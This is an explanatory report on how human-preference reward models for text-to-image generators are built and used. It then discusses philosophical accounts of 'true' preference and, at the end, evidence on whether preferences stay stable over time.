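# Human preference as a target for image generators: its stability, and what "true" preference could mean

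## How a preference score for images is made and used

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or FLUX, is a model that makes an image from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train a generator on very large numbers of captioned pictures, from which it learns what a picture with a given caption tends to look like. This is different from learning to make pictures that people like. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) listed common complaints at the time, which were missing or miscounted objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, and styles far from mainstream taste.

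Since 2023, researchers have tried to close this gap with recorded human judgments. They show people pairs of images for the same prompt, record which image each person picks, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks. The people whose judgments are recorded are called raters, and they may be paid annotators or ordinary users of a generator. The trained reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a single number, the score. Because human judging is slow and costs money, developers use the score instead when they tune a generator or compare it with others. This makes the score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. How good a proxy it is depends partly on engineering and partly on what people's preferences are like.

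### One judgment, from prompt to score

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a web app to collect preferences from people who wanted images for their own sake. A user types a prompt, such as "a lighthouse made of books", and the app shows her two images. She clicks the one she prefers, or marks a tie if neither stands out. The app keeps the winner on screen and replaces the loser with a new image for her to compare. This repeats until she changes the prompt.

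Each click produces one training example, made up of the prompt, the two images and a label. The label is [1, 0] if the person picked the first image, [0, 1] if they picked the second and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. It doesn't record their reasons, how strongly they felt, or what they wanted the picture for.

The resulting reward model, PickScore, began as CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers so that an image and a fitting caption get similar lists. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well the image matches the prompt. Before preference training, the score mainly measures that match. Training adjusts CLIP's internal weights so that the image the user picked tends to score higher. Kirstain and colleagues ran 4,000 training steps on 128 examples each, which took under an hour on eight graphics processors. On prompts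 it had not seen, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit for some ties. Random guessing reached 56.8% on that measure, and people guessing other users' picks reached 68.0%.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from picks to numbers, one needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly everyone in the field uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If image 1 has score r1 and image 2 has score r2, then

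P(image 1 beats image 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

If image 1 scores 1.2 and image 2 scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, the model predicts that people will prefer image 1 with probability 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%.

Training reverses this calculation. The developers start with the recorded picks and look for the scores that would have made them most probable. For each pair, they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual pick. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose image 1 and 1.17 if she chose image 2. The resulting correction raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. It is larger when the pick was more surprising, because it is proportional to the probability that the model assigned to the losing image, which is 0.31 if she chose image 1 and 0.69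 if she chose image 2. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training formulas of the main earlier reward models, which look different on paper, all reduce to this loss when one image wins outright.

Two consequences of the formula matter for everything that follows.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to both images' scores leaves the prediction at 69%. The two images in an ordinary training pair share a prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would not change any prediction either. The comparisons therefore do not determine how a score of 1.2 for a lighthouse relates to a score of 0.4 for a cat. Scores from different reward models are not directly comparable either. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark alongside its reward model, HPS v2. Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages 27.48 on that benchmark's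 animation prompts and −0.24 on the HPSv3 benchmark. Each average can be interpreted only by comparing it with other generators' scores on the same benchmark.

The formula also assumes one scale for everybody, because the score r depends on the image and the prompt but not on the rater. A prediction of 69% could describe a crowd in which each person picks image 1 about 69% of the time, or one in which 69% of people always pick image 1 and the rest never do. The same two scores fit both cases. The scores must be consistent across images too. If image 1 leads image 2 by 0.8 and image 2 leads image 3 by 0.8, then image 1 must lead image 3 by 1.6 and win about 83% of the time. If a majority of raters prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, no assignment of scores can reproduce those preferences.

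HPSv3 gives each image a mean score and a spread, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the spreads of the two images being compared, so that noisy or mistaken labels have less effect. The formula still uses one scale and has no term for the rater.

### Where the comparisons came from

Most of the reward models that researchers have published and reused come from five datasets. Four have already appeared in this report, either by name or through their reward models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the fifth, MHP, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*. They objected to reducing preference to one overall verdict and asked for four ratings per image.

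| Dataset | Reward model | Who judged | What raters had to do | Raters per pair | Where the images came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB, 2023, Xu and colleagues | ImageReward | Trained annotators from an annotation company | Rate each image for match with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, then rank 4–9 images | Apparently one, plus an inspector's check | Stable Diffusion, through the public collection DiffusionDB |
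| Pick-a-Pic, 2023, Kirstain and colleagues | PickScore | Users of a web app | Pick the better of two images for their own prompt, or a tie | One | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
| HPD v2, 2023, Wu and colleagues | HPS v2 | 50 contract labelers, 7 checkers | Rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", weighing quality and match with the prompt | One in the training set, ten in the test set | CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, some photographs; five more generators for testing |
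| MHP, 2024, Zhang and colleagues | MPS | 170 crowd annotators, 28 inspectors | Rate both images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall | Three | Six diffusion models, including Kolors and Stable Diffusion XL; three other generators for testing |
| HPDv3, 2025, Ma and colleagues | HPSv3 | Annotators who had passed a test; Midjourney users | Pick the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and more | 9–19; one for Midjourney picks | FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3, Midjourney and others, plus photographs |

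The rows differ most in whether the rater wrote the prompt. Pick-a-Pic users judge images made from their own prompts, so they presumably have some idea of what they wanted, as do Midjourney users who pick one of four results. The paid annotators see a stranger's prompt and have to guess what that person wanted. In HPD v2, they do not see the stranger's original wording. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB named one artist, Greg Rutkowski, and many mixed contradictory styles, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences before they generated any images.

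Paid annotators are also told which qualities to prioritize when they conflict. The ImageRewardDB guidelines put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of prompt match in most cases. The HPD v2 guidelines favor the more attractive and faithful-looking image even when a blurry or distorted one fits the prompt better, and use prompt match mainly to decide between images that look about equally good. Annotators for HPDv3 were warned not to consider only the match between text and image. Such instructions can shape the scores, so "human preference" means something slightly different in each dataset.

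The number of comparisons in a dataset can overstate the number of separate judgments behind it. The HPD v2 training set has 645,090 comparisons from 107,515 groups of four images. One labeler ranked each group, and each ranking yields six pairs. Because these pairs come from a single ranking, they cannot contradict one another, even if the labeler would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A when judging pairs separately. ImageRewardDB's 136,892 pairs also come from rankings. Pick-a-Pic collected judgments one pair at a time, though the previous winner always stayed on screen.

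Having more people rate each pair of images, as in HPDv3, at least shows where they disagree. But of the pairs that HPDv3's annotators judged, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on those where confidence in the majority's choice passed 95%.

### Which reward models are in use in 2026

The models of 2023 and 2024 all build on CLIP or on BLIP, a similar model from the same period. Their designs are now outdated, but they are still used. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 among the widely used reward models, alongside HPSv3. PickScore is also a training target for a current generator in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

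Most newer reward models are built on a vision-language model, which is a language model that can also process images. HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL-7B, which has seven billion parameters. In a test by HPSv3's makers, this backbone predicted 76.9% of the choices in HPDv3's test set, compared with 63.5% for a CLIP backbone. Ban and colleagues trained a larger Bradley–Terry reward model, with a backbone of 27 billion parameters, on about five million votes that users cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Most of the team work at Arena, a company that runs a public voting site for AI models. *DiT-Reward* (2026) predicts preference from the internal representations of an image generator, without a separate vision-language model.

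A reward model built on a stronger backbone does not keep all of that backbone's abilities. Su and colleagues tested whether reward models can tell a correct description of an image from a wrong one. The older models did little better than chance on several tests of spatial relations and counting. HPSv3 did better on most of them, but on Winoground, where the two captions mention the same things in different arrangements, it got 66.9% right, while the vision-language model they took as its starting point got 83.4%. Part of that gap may come from the choice of comparison model, since they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HPSv3's makers say they started from its predecessor. But they saw the same kind of loss when they fine-tuned a smaller model. Their explanation is that two images for one prompt usually differ in style and flaws as well as in accuracy, so a model can predict many of people's choices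 from appearance alone. They therefore added training pairs that keep the image the same and change the prompt.

### What developers do with a score

Developers use scores to filter a generator's training images, discarding those that score low. Stable Diffusion's data cleaning used an aesthetic predictor, which is related to a reward model but was trained on ratings of single images and does not use the prompt. Developers also filter preference datasets this way, so earlier scores influence what the next reward model learns. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues kept only the photographs in the top 10% of each category by aesthetic score, and they used a model trained on hand-picked comparisons to decide which older HPD v2 pairs to include in HPSv3's training data.

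Best-of-n selection uses a preference score without changing the generator. The developer generates n images for one prompt, scores them all and shows the user the top one. In tests by Kirstain and colleagues, who varied both the random starting noise and some stock phrases around the prompt, raters preferred the image selected using PickScore to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues selected from sets of 9, 25 and 64 images, and those picked using ImageReward beat randomly chosen ones in 77.1% of comparisons on average. The drawback is that the generator must make n images for every one shown.

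Fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so that a single attempt tends to score higher. In reinforcement learning the aim is to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the original generator)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned generator's output has drifted from the original's. The smaller β is, the further the generator can drift to reach a high score. Both Su and colleagues and Ban and colleagues use a method called DiffusionNFT. The generator makes a group of images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and each image gets a weight between 0 and 1 based on how its score compares with the group's. The update then moves the generator toward the images with high weights and away from those with low weights.

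A generator can be trained more directly when one can calculate how each small change in an image would change its score. Most current generators are diffusion models or similar models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture in steps. Xu and colleagues used 40 steps and found that after about 30 of them, the score could already be used to distinguish good images from bad. Their method, ReFL, stops at a random late step, scores the nearly finished picture and uses that calculation to adjust the generator towards higher scores. On 466 prompts from real users, people preferred the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the original in 58.8% of comparisons.

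Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model. The developer trains the generator on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the picked image relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the original generator. The ratio between the tuned and the original generator's probabilities serves as the score in the same Bradley–Terry formula, so the method still assumes one scale for everybody.

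Finally, researchers use the scores to rank generators. They run every generator on a fixed list of prompts and average its scores. HPS v2 uses 3,200 prompts in four styles, and HPSv3 uses 12,000 in twelve categories. The older standard, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how closely a batch of generated images resembles a batch of real ones and ignores the prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues compared nine generators, its ranking was almost the reverse of people's (a correlation of −0.90, against 0.92 for PickScore). Ranking generators is easier than predicting a single choice, because errors on single images largely cancel in an average. ImageReward agreed with raters on only 65% of individual pairs, yet it put six generators in the same order as human judges did. However, that comparison was small, one of the six generators was far behind the rest, and the judges were the researchers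 themselves.

An Elo leaderboard ranks generators directly from people's votes. On Arena's leaderboard, users compare two images without knowing which generators made them, and each generator gets a rating from its wins and losses, as chess players do. On the usual Elo scale, a generator rated d points above another has a 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) probability of beating it, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with rescaled scores.

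Ban and colleagues used this leaderboard to test their tuning, which combined the preference score with automatic checklists for faithfulness to the prompt. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1202 points, which on the usual scale means the tuned version would beat the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1224, which implies a win rate of about 53%. The tuning therefore improved results with real voters as well as the preference score. But the reward model had been trained on votes from the same site, so the result shows that Arena's voters prefer the tuned generators in Arena's kind of comparison, not how far that preference extends to other people or other ways of using an image.

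### Three questions that a score leaves open

Three questions about preference scores need separate evidence. The first is whether users have a settled preference to measure. If a user choosing between two lighthouse images would have clicked the other one an hour later, her click reflected her mood at the time more than a lasting taste, and even a perfect predictor of clicks would be predicting something that changes.

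Even if a person would choose the same image every time, the score may not capture her preference, because the reward model was trained on other people's choices, made under other instructions, and uses one scale for all of them.

Even if the score predicts her choices well among the images that generators ordinarily produce, raising it may not serve her. Tuning pushes a generator toward images that score higher than almost anything the raters saw, and a formula fitted to their picks may no longer hold there. Accuracy on a test set helps answer the second question, whether the score predicts her choices. It is little evidence on the first question and, by itself, no evidence on the third, whether raising the score serves her.

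## What "true" preference could mean

Whether a user has a settled preference, and whether a score measures it, depends on what counts as her preference. Suppose a designer working on an anti-litter campaign asks a generator for a drab, badly lit photograph of an underpass full of rubbish and gets two images. One is drab, as she asked. The other is attractive, with low golden light on wet concrete, and she clicks on it after only a glance. A week later, when she lays out the poster, she finds the attractive image useless because it makes the underpass look inviting.

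A reward model trained on her click would learn that she preferred the handsome image. Many people would say she really wanted the drab one. They might mean that she would have picked it after more thought, that it does what she needed, or that people experienced in judging images would rate it higher. A score that fits one of these claims may not fit the others.

### Actual choice

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists study what people buy instead of theorising about the satisfaction they feel. This became the theory of revealed preference. If a person picks x when she could have had y, she reveals a preference for x over y. The theory also requires her choices to be consistent, so she must not pick y on another occasion when she could have had x, and her choices must not form a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. If they are consistent, an economist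 can give every option a number, called its utility, so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. The numbers summarise her choices and need not measure any feeling.

On this reading, the designer preferred the handsome image, and a score only has to predict her click. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore to predict clicks like hers.

The best argument for defining true preference as actual choice is that anyone can observe a choice, and the person choosing decides what counts as her preference. Someone who says that the designer really preferred the drab image needs evidence other than her choice, and risks substituting his own taste for hers.

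The hardest case for this reading is a person who reverses her own choice. When the designer lays out the poster, she discards the handsome image she picked earlier and uses the drab one, though the images haven't changed. We could remove the contradiction by saying that she first chose an image to click on and then an image to print. But if we can redescribe the options whenever choices conflict, no choices could ever count as inconsistent.

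The usual solution in machine learning is to treat some choices as noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the standard model, called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability that a person picks option c proportional to

exp(β × utility of c)

When β is zero, the rater picks at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always picking the option with the highest utility. For two images and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities in place of scores. On this reading, the formula describes raters who each have a fixed ranking and sometimes fail to act on it.

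Choices alone cannot show that raters choose what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her preferences and one who systematically acts against them. Inferring preferences from clicks therefore requires a view about when people make mistakes, and anyone who holds such a view already accepts that people can choose what they do not prefer.

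### Informed preference

In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a strong passing emotion. True preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

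The philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea in the 1980s. Complete knowledge would change a person, and what suits the changed person may not suit her as she is. A designer who knew everything about photography, for example, might be bored by both images. Railton therefore asked what a person's fully informed self would want her actual self to want. In this case, it is the image that the fully informed designer would recommend to her actual self, who has a poster to finish.

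The designer's informed preference is presumably for the drab image. To capture it, a score would have to predict a different pick from the one she made when the app asked her. Developers could approximate informed preference by collecting judgments from people who had taken their time and tried to use the image. None of the five datasets described above was collected this way.

The best argument for informed preference is that people correct their own choices in this way all the time, and the designer herself would call her click a mistake. Even critics of the approach accept some clear cases. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) mentions energy suppliers that sell an identical product on different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to find the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, since people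 would rather pay less for the same thing.

In other cases, it is harder to say which preference is the true one. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in 1990 in which each student in one group received a coffee mug and said at which prices they would sell it back. Students in another group chose between a mug and the same amounts of money. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash, yet the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told that you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but this does not show whether the sellers valued it too highly or the choosers valued it too little, and no further fact about mugs would settle the question.

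### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that cases like the mug are a problem for the whole idea of informed preference. They criticize a method that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Economists who use it try to work out what people would have chosen without errors, and recommend policies that satisfy those corrected preferences. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

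The critique uses Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example, in which a customer called Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. To find his corrected preference, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of attention, knowledge, intelligence or willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge does not settle how much health should count against pleasure, he has no reason to rank either food above the other. He still feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it. Removing every error from Joe's thinking may therefore leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

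If a fully rational person must have a consistent ranking, SuperReasoner could make one up, arbitrarily if necessary, but it would be strange to say that Joe had held that ranking all along. The method gives a definite answer only if each person contains what Infante and colleagues call an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. They find it odd that behavioural economists assume this, because the field began by doubting that ordinary thinking produces such consistency.

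Hausman replied that one can identify Joe's real preference without any inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman argued, that is evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer that Joe's regrets depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he might have regretted the fruit if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake. Asking Joe which moment shows his true self would not help, because his answer might also depend on when he was asked.

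*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, which distinguishes procedural rationality, or how a person reasons, from structural rationality, or whether her attitudes fit together. If correcting preferences means making a person's attitudes coherent, we need not suppose that a flawless reasoner sits inside her. This answers the charge of bad psychology. It is less clear that it solves the problem of the cake, since Joe could become coherent by always choosing cake or by always choosing fruit. Thoma (2020), who considers how welfare economics could still respect people's own judgments, calls the critique powerful.

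How strong the critique is for image choices depends on the case. The designer wrote "drab" and "badly lit" before she saw either picture, so there is evidence of her mistake that doesn't come from a later mood. But suppose both photographs would work on the poster, the handsome one because it would make more people stop and the drab one because it would make the point more plainly. She could know this and still lean toward whichever image the app happened to show on the left.

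### Purpose

On the purpose reading, the preferred image is the one that better serves the prompt author's purpose, regardless of which image she clicks or likes. The designer may enjoy looking at the handsome photograph and still complain that it fails on the poster. The nearest idea in the AI literature is what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a goodness-of-a-kind judgment, which concerns how well something does as a thing of a certain kind or at a certain task. For example, a person who hates cooking can still recognise a good kitchen knife.

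On this reading, the drab image is better if the designer is right about the campaign, which depends on how the people who walk past the poster respond. If the handsome photograph would persuade more of them to use a bin, it is the better image for her purpose, even if she finds it useless.

Purpose can also differ from informed preference. Suppose the designer knows every relevant fact, including that the drab image would reduce litter more, but still wants the handsome one because it would look better in her portfolio. Her informed preference is then for the handsome image, even though the drab one would better serve the purpose of the prompt.

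A score for purpose would have to predict how well an image works for its intended use, which depends on more than the prompt and the image. A film student might type the designer's exact words to get a lighting reference for a night scene, and the golden version might suit him better. A score based only on the prompt and the image would rate that version the same for both of them. Developers would also need different evidence, such as whether people kept the image, how they used it and what happened when they did.

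The best argument for this reading is that prompts are requests, and people usually have a reason for making them. The reading explains how someone can reasonably complain about a beautiful image, and why she might ask for an ugly one on purpose. The philosopher Alice Helliwell's work on aesthetic alignment and experiments with deliberately ugly images both address requests of the second kind.

Judging images by how well they serve a person's aim is hardest when she has no aim beyond seeing something she likes, as when someone types "a lighthouse made of books" on an idle evening. Serving her purpose then just means pleasing her. Other people work out what they want by looking at the generator's images, so the aim that is supposed to settle which image is better changes as they look. A commissioned image can also have several aims. The designer of an anti-litter poster wants less litter,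 her client may want to avoid offending the council, and nothing in the prompt shows which matters more.

### Standard of taste

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) argues that some people are better placed to judge than others, and that the joint verdict of these better judges is the standard of taste. Hume was responding to a conflict in common opinion. People say there is no disputing about taste, since nobody can be wrong about what they enjoy, yet the same people would think it absurd to call the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal.

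Hume gave five marks of a true judge. She has good sense, so she can follow how the parts of a work fit together and what the work is for. She has delicacy, which means she notices small ingredients that others miss. She has practice with the kind of work in question, and she has compared many examples of different quality. She has also freed herself from prejudice, which for Hume included being able to take the point of view of the audience the work was made for.

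Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The story supports a standard of taste by showing that some disagreements about liking arise because one person notices what another has missed. A rater who glances at a photograph can likewise miss a sixth finger or a shadow that falls the wrong way.

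Practised judges of photography might well choose the handsome image if they saw the designer's two images with no explanation. But Hume held that every work has an end and that a critic should judge how well the work suits it. Judges who knew about the campaign would probably choose the drab image, which would make it the better one by Hume's standard. A score would have to predict these judges' joint verdict, so developers would need to select raters who have Hume's five marks of a good critic and tell them what the image was for. Adding more ordinary raters would not be enough, because a large group can miss the same subtle details as a small one.

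Many philosophers now treat true judges as an ideal, not as actual critics. They say that an object's aesthetic value depends on the pleasure it would give to judges with perfectly developed sensibilities. Van der Berg, in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, describes this as the most influential response to disagreement among people who think that beauty lies in the power to please. Others take the opposite extreme and hold that each person sets her own standard at each moment. On that view, the designer could make one click and the opposite click an hour later without being mistaken about beauty either time.

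Hume himself described the hardest case for his standard, in which good judges disagree because of temperament or national custom and none of them is at fault. A man may like Ovid best at twenty, when his feelings are warm, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and Hume did not think he was wrong at twenty. In such cases, the judges have no joint verdict that a score could predict.

Critics also ask why anyone should care what the judges like. Van der Berg reports the philosopher James Shelley's argument that if the value of art lies in pleasure, a person who takes great delight in a mediocre picture has gained something, and the true judges, who cannot enjoy it, are missing out. The theory then seems to recommend the mistake that the judges were meant to correct. Other critics say that the ideal leaves no room for personal attachments to particular works, or that real expertise is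 much more specialised. An expert in campaign posters, for example, may not be a good judge of fantasy illustration.

The philosopher Matthew Kieran also objects that ordinary people cannot know what ideal judges would recommend. Van der Berg suggests that defenders of the theory could reply that it uses the judges to define beauty, and a definition can be correct even if it gives no practical guidance. Developers of a reward model cannot use this reply, because they have to collect the verdicts from someone.

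### Preferences that the question creates

Informed preference requires that the designer would rank the two images in a definite way if she thought well enough. Revealed preference theory requires that her choices reflect a single ranking. Some psychologists doubt that people usually have such rankings. They think a person often constructs a preference when asked for it, and that the way she is asked affects the preference she constructs.

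Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave the classic evidence in 1971 that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked. They showed people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. One bet gave a good chance of a small win, and the other a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A single ranking cannot explain this, because the safer bet ranks higher by choice and lower by price. A common explanation is that people focus more on the amounts they could win when they have to answer with an amount of money.

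Infante and colleagues use the same finding to argue against the idea of eliciting preferences "without bias". Asking people to choose between options and asking them to price each one both seem fair ways to find out what they prefer, yet the two methods give systematically different answers for some pairs of options. Something similar could happen with images, since some datasets collect scores and others collect choices. If the two methods gave different results for a pair of images, it would not be obvious which result reflected the rater's preference.

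This view does not imply that all preferences are arbitrary. Someone who has always hated liquorice does not construct a new opinion each time someone offers her some. The view is most plausible when the options are unfamiliar and each is better in some respect, which is often true of two freshly generated images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person constructing a preference by evaluating the options against several standards, weighing the results against each other, and then deciding. The standards may last for years even if the weighing happens on the spot.

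On this view, the designer had an aim before she opened the app but no ranking of these two images. She constructed a preference for the handsome one when she glanced at them, because their looks counted most when they were what she could take in at once. She constructed a preference for the drab one when she laid out the poster, because the campaign then counted most. A score would have to predict how a certain kind of person would answer a certain question under certain conditions. Repeated judgments of the same images can show how much the answers actually vary.

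Sometimes the weighing produces no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. Experiments suggest that such gaps are real. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Philosophers use a test to separate gaps from ties. If the designer finds two images equally good, a slight improvement to one of them, such as removing a stray reflection, should make her prefer it. If she still cannot choose, the images were not equal. Pick-a-Pic users would mark a tie both when they find two images equally good and when they cannot compare them, and training would push the two images' scores together in either case.

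### What "only a proxy" takes for granted

People who distrust preference scores often say that a score is only a proxy. Written out as premises, the complaint is:

1. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something else, its target.
2. A score can be a poor proxy only if it can differ from its target.
3. It can differ from its target only if something other than the score determines the target.
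4. The target of a preference score is the person's preference.
5. Therefore, anyone who calls the score a poor proxy assumes that something other than the score determines what the person prefers.

The first three premises are close to definitions. The meaning of the complaint depends on what "preference" means in the fourth. If it means actual choice, the score is a proxy for clicks, and its faults are wrong predictions. PickScore makes plenty of these, but on this reading a click cannot be wrong, so the designer's experience with the poster is no evidence against a score that favoured the handsome image.

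Usually the critic is making a stronger claim, that the clicks are also a proxy. This requires a target that clicks can fail to match, such as informed preference, purpose or the standard of taste. With any of these targets there are two gaps, one between the score and the clicks and another between the clicks and the target. A more accurate reward model narrows only the first gap, so a model that predicted every click perfectly could still favour the handsome image.

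Now suppose the designer had no preference between the images until the app asked her. The score can still predict her answer wrongly, so it can still be a proxy in a modest sense, but we can no longer treat her click as an imperfect measurement of a ranking she already had. A bathroom scale on thick carpet may misread a person's weight, but the weight exists, and moving the scale to a hard floor gives a better estimate of it. If asking creates the preference, however, a glance and a long look produce two preferences, and the second is no more accurate than the first. A developer who wants to use the long look needs some other reason, for example that it better matches the conditions in which people will use the image.

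The critic can still make the complaint by basing it on the designer's purpose, which was to reduce litter. She had that aim before she saw the two photographs, and it did not depend on how anyone asked her about them. A score can be a bad proxy for how well an image serves that aim even if she had no ranking of the images. The case for constructed preferences is therefore a much stronger objection to informed preference, which needs a ranking that careful thought would uncover, than to purpose.

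### The case against preference as the target

The meaning of preference matters in AI well beyond image generation. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. They begin by pointing out that a preference shows only that someone considers one thing better than another, not why. Without her reasons, it is hard to know what she would want in a new case. If the designer had clicked the drab photograph, a system that learned only from her click might infer that she likes underexposed pictures and offer her a gloomy wedding invitation.

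Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that preferences change. Some changes come from learning facts, and a system that aimed at informed preference could allow for those. But people also drift, adapt to what is available to them, and deliberately change what they value, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better. In such cases the later preference may be no better informed than the earlier one, and we need another principle to decide which should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences derive from values, reasons and social norms, and that AI systems should aim at standards that suit their role and are negotiated by the people affected.

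According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, much of what developers call learning from human preferences already works this way. Raters of chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their judgments are data about a standard rather than about what they want for themselves. The paid annotators of image datasets are in a similar position. Xu and colleagues gave theirs guidelines that set a standard, and ImageReward's scores partly reflect how the annotators applied it.

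Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that a single reward number can be appropriate for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. A defender of preference scores can reply that an image generator looks like a tool for this kind of task. It doesn't make decisions about how people live, and a user who picks between two pictures trades off realism, beauty and fit with the prompt without much difficulty. On this view, her pick is good enough for the purpose.

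The reply works to the extent that the trade-offs are the same from one request to the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models to be reasonable guides in the context where raters gave their judgments, but unreliable outside it. One possible remedy they mention is to learn a separate score for each value and combine the scores with weights that depend on the context. The four ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected for each image would be a start, but someone would still have to choose the weights for each request. If a generator made only wallpaper, one set of weights might suit everyone. But the designer's generator also makes birthday cards, and the golden light that ruined her poster could suit one of those.

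## Whether one person's preference stays the same

A person's preference is stable to the extent that her judgments of the same images at two different times agree. To test this directly, researchers can ask her to judge the images again, which psychologists call a retest. For pairwise comparisons, the simplest measure is the share of pairs in which she picks the same image both times.

A retest can also show whether a Bradley–Terry prediction that the first image will win 69% of the time comes from raters who waver or from raters with fixed but different preferences. Raters with fixed preferences would all repeat their choices. A rater who picks the first image 69% of the time would pick it twice with probability 0.69² and pick the second image twice with probability 0.31², so she would repeat her choice about 57% of the time.

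Two judgments by the same person can disagree because her taste or standards have changed, or because of random variation, where her taste stays the same but momentary attention or mood decides a close choice. One retest cannot fully separate the two, though they tend to produce different patterns. Random variation should cause about as much disagreement after a week as after six months, and should raise ratings as often as it lowers them. Real change tends to grow with time and often shifts ratings in one direction.

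### Rankings two weeks apart

*How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) analysed rankings by 76 people aged 3 to 99. The images came in four sets of eight: painted landscapes, photographs of the same landscapes, painted portraits and photographs of the same sitters. For each set, participants arranged the eight prints, laid out on a table in random order, from least to most favourite. They all repeated the task two weeks later, but had not known in advance that they would.

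The stability index is 4 minus the average number of places an image moved between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 4. A complete reversal gives 0, because the eight images move four places on average, and two random rankings give about 1.37.

| Age group | People | Average places moved | Stability index | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 22% |
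| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 | 2.80 | 54% |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 | 2.68 | 50% |
| 20–22 (undergraduates) | 16 | 1.07 | 2.93 | 59% |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 | 2.79 | 54% |
| Elderly (average 74) | 15 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 36% |

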